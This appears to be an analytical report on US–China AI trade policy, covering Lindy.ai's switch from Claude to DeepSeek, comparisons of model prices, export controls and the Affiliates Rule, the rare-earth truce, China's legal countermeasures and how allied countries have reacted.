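The best-known American company to replace an American model with a Chinese one is Lindy.ai, a San Francisco start-up whose AI assistants manage email and calendars. Its founder, Flo Crivello, said in NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (July 2026) that Anthropic had been Lindy's largest expense, higher than the payroll for more than two dozen employees. He said that DeepSeek-V4 was "10x cheaper" and had saved the company millions of dollars.

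Crivello told NPR that Lindy had moved all its traffic. But Škvorc (2026), one of Lindy's engineers, writes in *Migrating from Claude to DeepSeek* that the company moved most of its traffic to the small Flash version of DeepSeek V4, and that Claude Sonnet still runs when a user chooses it or a task needs a stronger model. Costs fell by about 90% on the traffic that moved.

Lindy's switch to DeepSeek took weeks. Engineers replayed real tasks through several models and adjusted their prompts until DeepSeek scored about as well as the old setup. They then gave it to a small group of users to see whether those people used the assistant less. An earlier candidate, Kimi K2.5, had done well on the replayed tasks but failed with real users, one of whom felt that the assistant had undergone brain surgery overnight. A given model's scores also varied by host, perhaps because some hosts ran compressed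 versions. If a ban made DeepSeek unavailable, Lindy would have to repeat much of this testing with a new model.

A ban on payments to DeepSeek might not affect Lindy, though. Lindy buys from a host, Atlas Cloud, which The Decoder reports is an American company using machines in the United States. Atlas Cloud probably owes DeepSeek nothing, and a company that ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines would owe nothing either.

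### What a switch back would cost

Lindy's saving came partly from choosing a smaller model, so it overstates the price gap between comparable American and Chinese models. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek's new AI model is by far the cheapest of well-known models* (2026) reports the research firm Artificial Analysis's estimates of the average cost of running one of its tests in August 2026. The test cost 3 cents with DeepSeek V4 Flash, 86 cents with Kimi K3, $1.86 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $3.15 with Claude Fable 5. But both American models scored higher than both Chinese ones.

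The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation made a closer comparison in April. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) compares DeepSeek's larger model with GPT-5.4 mini, the American model nearest to it in ability and price. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, counting only tasks that both models solved. Its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher than GPT-5.4 mini's, much less than a tenfold difference.

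Both Chinese and American companies have cut their prices since. DeepSeek cut the price of V4 Pro by 75% in late May, according to Global Times' *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (2026). OpenAI then cut the price of its small GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80% in July, and in September it charged at most half that reduced price for Luna's successor, according to Woolf's *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (2026).

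The table shows what the bookkeeping start-up would pay each month, at the developers' list prices, for its one billion input tokens and 200 million output tokens. The prices for DeepSeek V4 Flash are from August, and those for the other models are from their release.

| Model | Developer | Price per million tokens, input and output | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Chinese | $0.14 and $0.28 | $196 |
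| GPT-6 Luna | American | $0.10 and $0.50 | $200 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Chinese | $2 and $10 | $4,000 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | American | $2 and $10 | $4,000 |
| Kimi K3 | Chinese | $3 and $15 | $6,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | American | $4 and $20 | $8,000 |

At these prices, a start-up that had to give up Kimi K3 would save $2,000 a month by moving to GPT-6.1 Sol. Moving from V4 Flash to GPT-6 Luna would cost an extra $4.

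The real difference could be larger, because models need different numbers of tokens for the same task. Sellers also charge less for cached input, which is text the model processed earlier in a conversation. Woolf estimates that cached text makes up 96% to 99% of what coding agents spend on tokens. OpenAI charges $0.01 per million cached tokens for GPT-6 Luna, and DeepSeek charges $0.0028 for V4 Flash, so $1,000 of cached reading with DeepSeek would cost about $3,600 with OpenAI. The cost of running an assistant that rereads long email threads might rise similarly. If Lindy went back to Claude on the terms it had when it left, its bill for that traffic would rise about tenfold. Crivello has said that Lindy would return if Anthropic cut its prices.

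Many companies have less at stake than Lindy. Fortune (2026) reported in July that businesses were trying Chinese models for some tasks and keeping American ones for others. Jon Gordner, who runs the start-up Comment.io, told NPR that a cheaper model was not worth two or three extra weeks of fixing its mistakes. Gordner expects to look at Chinese models once American companies stop selling subscriptions at a discount.

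A ban might also raise costs for companies that have never used a Chinese model. If Chinese competition forced down OpenAI's and Anthropic's prices, removing it could let them rise again. Woolf thinks the two companies were partly reacting to each other, but that an 80% price cut must have had some outside cause. OpenAI's chart suggests that without the cut, Luna would have been worse value than DeepSeek V4 Pro. But some of the fall in prices comes from cheaper computing, which a ban would not undo. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 needs less computing than the model it replaced. The two companies would also still compete for the same customers. No one has measured how much each cause contributed.

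### Sales that American companies give up

Restrictions on Chinese customers cost American sellers money directly. Anthropic estimated its loss at several hundred million dollars. Chip sellers have lost far more. When the United States began requiring export licences for Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for chips it could no longer sell. That October its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's share of China's market for advanced chips had fallen from 95% to zero.

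Critics of exclusion argue that the lost customers also strengthen Chinese competitors, and there is some evidence for this. Baidu, Alibaba and Zhipu offered OpenAI's API users in China free tokens and help moving their software after OpenAI announced in June 2024 that it would block them. A customer that has rewritten its prompts and tested a new model, as Lindy did, has less reason to return.

But China was already keeping American AI out. Rules from 2023 require companies to register chatbots and similar services before offering them to the public, and let regulators block foreign services that don't comply. Apple turned to Alibaba for the AI features on iPhones in China. American companies therefore could not have won most of this market even if they had wanted to.

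Chip sales provide a partial test of the critics' argument. In August 2025 Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 again in return for 15% of the revenue. If American exclusion had been the main obstacle, sales should have recovered. Instead, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chip, and in September the internet regulator told large technology companies to stop ordering another Nvidia model made for China. Reuters reported in November that state-funded data centres had to use domestic chips. But Beijing may have wanted independence from Nvidia because Washington had cut off supplies before, so the American restrictions may still be partly responsible.

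Chinese companies still want American products. They rented Nvidia chips in South-East Asia until the November rule, and the largest bought OpenAI and Google models through Singapore. MiniMax's secret use of Claude suggests that a frontier developer will go to some trouble for the best model. Chinese-owned shops and banks that need help with office work can probably make do with Qwen or DeepSeek, so these are the customers Anthropic's policy is most likely to have lost to Chinese competitors. Anthropic has not published where those customers went and probably doesn't know.

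### What Chinese developers would lose

Some Chinese developers depend heavily on foreign customers, but there is no sign in the figures that those customers pay for much of the training. MiniMax reported revenue of about $53 million for the first nine months of 2025 in the prospectus for its January 2026 Hong Kong listing, with more than 70% coming from customers outside mainland China. It spent roughly $180 million on research and development in the same period. Even if serving those foreign customers had cost nothing, their payments would have covered only about a fifth of that spending, and only some of them were American. Investors covered most of the rest.

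DeepSeek relies on investors too. Nolan reports that the funding it was seeking in August would have valued it at $74 billion, about a thousand times its revenue for the first seven months of the year. DeepSeek has reported a high gross margin on its API. That is hard to reconcile with what an unnamed industry insider told Global Times in June, that DeepSeek's token prices were close to the cost of the electricity alone, in which case its sales could not help pay for training. The company's own figure deserves more weight.

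Losing foreign customers would hurt Chinese developers more if they could not make money at home. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Chinese laboratories cut some API prices by as much as 99% in the six months to November. At least one has instead chosen to charge a premium for its strongest model. Developers that want to charge a premium have a good reason to look for customers abroad.

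Earlier American restrictions did far more damage when they cut off supplies than when they cut off customers. ZTE, a Chinese telecoms manufacturer, said in May 2018 that its main operations had stopped, less than a month after the United States barred it from buying American parts. Huawei had been largely shut out of the American market for years, yet its revenue kept growing until 2020, when it reached 891 billion yuan. The United States tightened controls on its chip supply that year, and revenue fell by 29% in 2021, partly because Huawei had sold its Honor phone business. By 2024 revenue had recovered to 862 billion yuan.

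Moonshot, an AI laboratory, differs from a phone maker like Huawei, but it also needs advanced chips. If the comparison holds, losing American customers would slow Moonshot less than losing its rented computing would. Huawei's recovery also suggests that a supply restriction's effects can fade within a few years if the company has a large home market and state support.

### The bargain over rare earths

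China mines most of the world's rare earths and refines more than 90% of them. On 9 October 2025, ten days after the Affiliates Rule took effect, Beijing announced its broadest controls on them yet. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) explains that the controls added five metals to the restricted list and, for the first time, covered products made abroad with Chinese rare earths. They also included a 50 percent rule, under which Beijing would normally refuse exports to companies on its own control lists and to subsidiaries at least half owned by those companies.

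President Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff on Chinese goods, but the two governments reached a deal before it took effect. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China would suspend the October controls, drop its investigations of American chip companies and buy at least 25 million tonnes of soybeans a year. The United States would lower some tariffs and suspend the Affiliates Rule for a year. *United States and China Negotiate One-Year Trade Deal*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley, more directly describes the rule's suspension as coming "in return for" the delay of the October controls.

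The White House overstated the deal when it claimed that China had effectively removed the controls it had imposed since 2023. Since April 2025, Chinese exporters have needed a licence for each sale of seven other rare earths, including two used in the magnets of electric vehicles and missiles, and Global Rift notes that this requirement never stopped. Beijing therefore kept some of its leverage during the truce.

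China and the United States both extended their sides of the deal in November 2026, after talks in September and a video call on 6 November (Ma, 2026, *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*). China announced its extension on 9 November, the day the American one took effect.

| Suspended measure | Whose measure | End of the suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliates Rule | American | 10 January 2027 |
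| October 2025 rare-earth controls | Chinese | 10 January 2027 |
| Export controls on 16 American companies and other bodies | Chinese | About 10 January 2027 |
| Trade restrictions on 11 others | Chinese | About 10 January 2027 |
| Near-total ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | Chinese | 27 January 2027 |

The rare-earth date comes from AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The next two come from Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) and Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026). China addressed the last measure in a separate announcement on 24 November, reported in People's Daily Online's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). If the truce collapsed on 10 January, Beijing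 could still reimpose that ban.

### Why a rule that can be traded deters less

A company has less reason to change its behaviour if it expects the next round of trade talks to remove a rule. Suppose a Chinese chipmaker on the Entity List has an unlisted subsidiary that wants American equipment. Under a permanent Affiliates Rule, the chipmaker would have to restructure, find another supplier or do without. Under the suspension, the subsidiary has had more than a year to order machines that will last for many years. If the rule returned, the subsidiary would need a licence for American spare parts, but it could hope for another suspension.

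The wording of the original pause encouraged such hopes. The pause was to end in November 2026 "absent a future extension", which the law firm Squire Patton Boggs took as a sign that the rule might remain a bargaining tool. The Bureau of Industry and Security later extended the pause without considering the public comments it had received on the rule. The new date therefore seems to reflect the trade talks rather than a judgement about whether the rule works.

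Using restrictions as bargaining chips also gives each government a reason to create more of them. China's October controls won it a concession on the Affiliates Rule, so Beijing has learned that a new control can be useful in negotiations even if it never takes full effect. Chinese experts say the United States does this too, and Ma reports that they urged Washington to stop using new restrictions as leverage.

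Uncertainty can still discourage long commitments. A cloud company planning a five-year service built around Kimi K3 has to consider the risk of a ban in any of those years, while a subsidiary buying one machine only needs the Affiliates Rule to be suspended on the day the machine ships. Thompson Hine (2025), another law firm, told exporters to expect the rule to return and to use the pause to improve their ownership checks.

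### China's legal countermeasures

China responded angrily to the American order against DeepSeek, but the response has had no visible consequences. On 20 October 2026 the Commerce Ministry called the order discriminatory and an abuse of national security, according to the Xinhua report *China firmly opposes US sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). It promised "all necessary measures" but named none, and three weeks later it extended the truce. The ministry also described the order as covering Chinese AI companies in general, although the order names only DeepSeek and its affiliates.

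The same statement objected to recent American sanctions on Chinese companies for stealing trade secrets. Those companies presumably included no AI developers, since Washington had still not punished any a month later.

The ministry complained of "discriminatory restrictive measures", a phrase that also appears in China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021. That law forbids anyone to carry out, or help carry out, such measures by a foreign country against Chinese citizens or companies. A Chinese company harmed as a result can sue in a Chinese court. The government can also freeze the property of people and organisations involved in the measures and ban dealings with them.

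If OFAC sanctioned Moonshot, American law would forbid a large American host such as Microsoft from paying it, and Moonshot could then sue Microsoft in China for complying. Microsoft has customers and staff in China, so it could lose something either way, though it would almost certainly obey OFAC. The bookkeeping start-up would face less risk because it has nothing in China for a court to seize.

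Beijing can also punish a company for a decision that no government ordered. Its "unreliable entity list" covers foreign companies that stop normal business with Chinese ones or discriminate against them. In February 2025 Beijing added PVH, the American owner of Calvin Klein, after accusing it of boycotting Xinjiang cotton. Anthropic's refusal to serve Chinese-owned companies seems to fit the description at least as well. But being listed threatens a company's sales, suppliers and investments in China, and Anthropic doesn't offer its services there. Beijing has more influence over companies whose founders or assets are in China, as it showed when it made Meta give up Manus.

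### How other countries have reacted

Outside the United States and China, the Affiliates Rule probably did its greatest damage at Nexperia, a Dutch company that makes simple chips for cars. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, was on the Entity List, so the rule would have extended the restrictions to Nexperia. The Dutch government took control of the company in the autumn of 2025, a step that *United States and China Negotiate One-Year Trade Deal* describes as likely related to the rule. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories. Carmakers ran short of chips, and Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico. China agreed to let the exports resume as part of its trade deal with the United States.

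Several American allies restricted DeepSeek well before the US federal order. In early 2025 Italy's privacy regulator blocked the DeepSeek app, and Australia and Taiwan banned it from government use. South Korea stopped new downloads in February 2025 and allowed them again in April, after DeepSeek changed how it handled personal data. These measures were about privacy and government security, and private businesses could usually keep running DeepSeek's weights. No ally appears to have banned payments to Chinese AI developers. The European Union and Britain use ownership tests in their own financial sanctions, but don't apply them to Chinese-owned AI customers as a class.

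South-East Asian governments have tried to keep both sides' business. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system that would use Huawei chips and DeepSeek's models, but withdrew the remarks about Huawei a day later. In July, Malaysia began requiring a permit to send American AI chips out of the country. The requirement helped the United States against smuggling, but Malaysian data centres could still rent the same chips to Chinese customers. The American rule of November 2026 now restricts those rentals. Singapore's national AI programme, which had previously used Meta's Llama, chose Alibaba's Qwen as the basis for a model for the region's languages.

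The United States has also tried persuasion. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* reports that 35 countries signed a declaration on AI under Pax Silica, an American project to build an AI and chip supply chain that depends less on China. Signing a declaration commits a country to little, and some partners are hedging. The United Arab Emirates says its goal is "strategic autonomy", and the European Union stressed digital sovereignty after Fable 5 was withdrawn in June.

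Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department official, expects such worries to push much of the world at least slightly towards Chinese open-weight models. Khan's side of the debate wants Washington to export more American AI, but his prediction is plausible because nobody can switch off downloaded weights as Anthropic switched off Fable. An American payment ban would not remove that advantage, and Moonshot could still charge customers in all of these countries.
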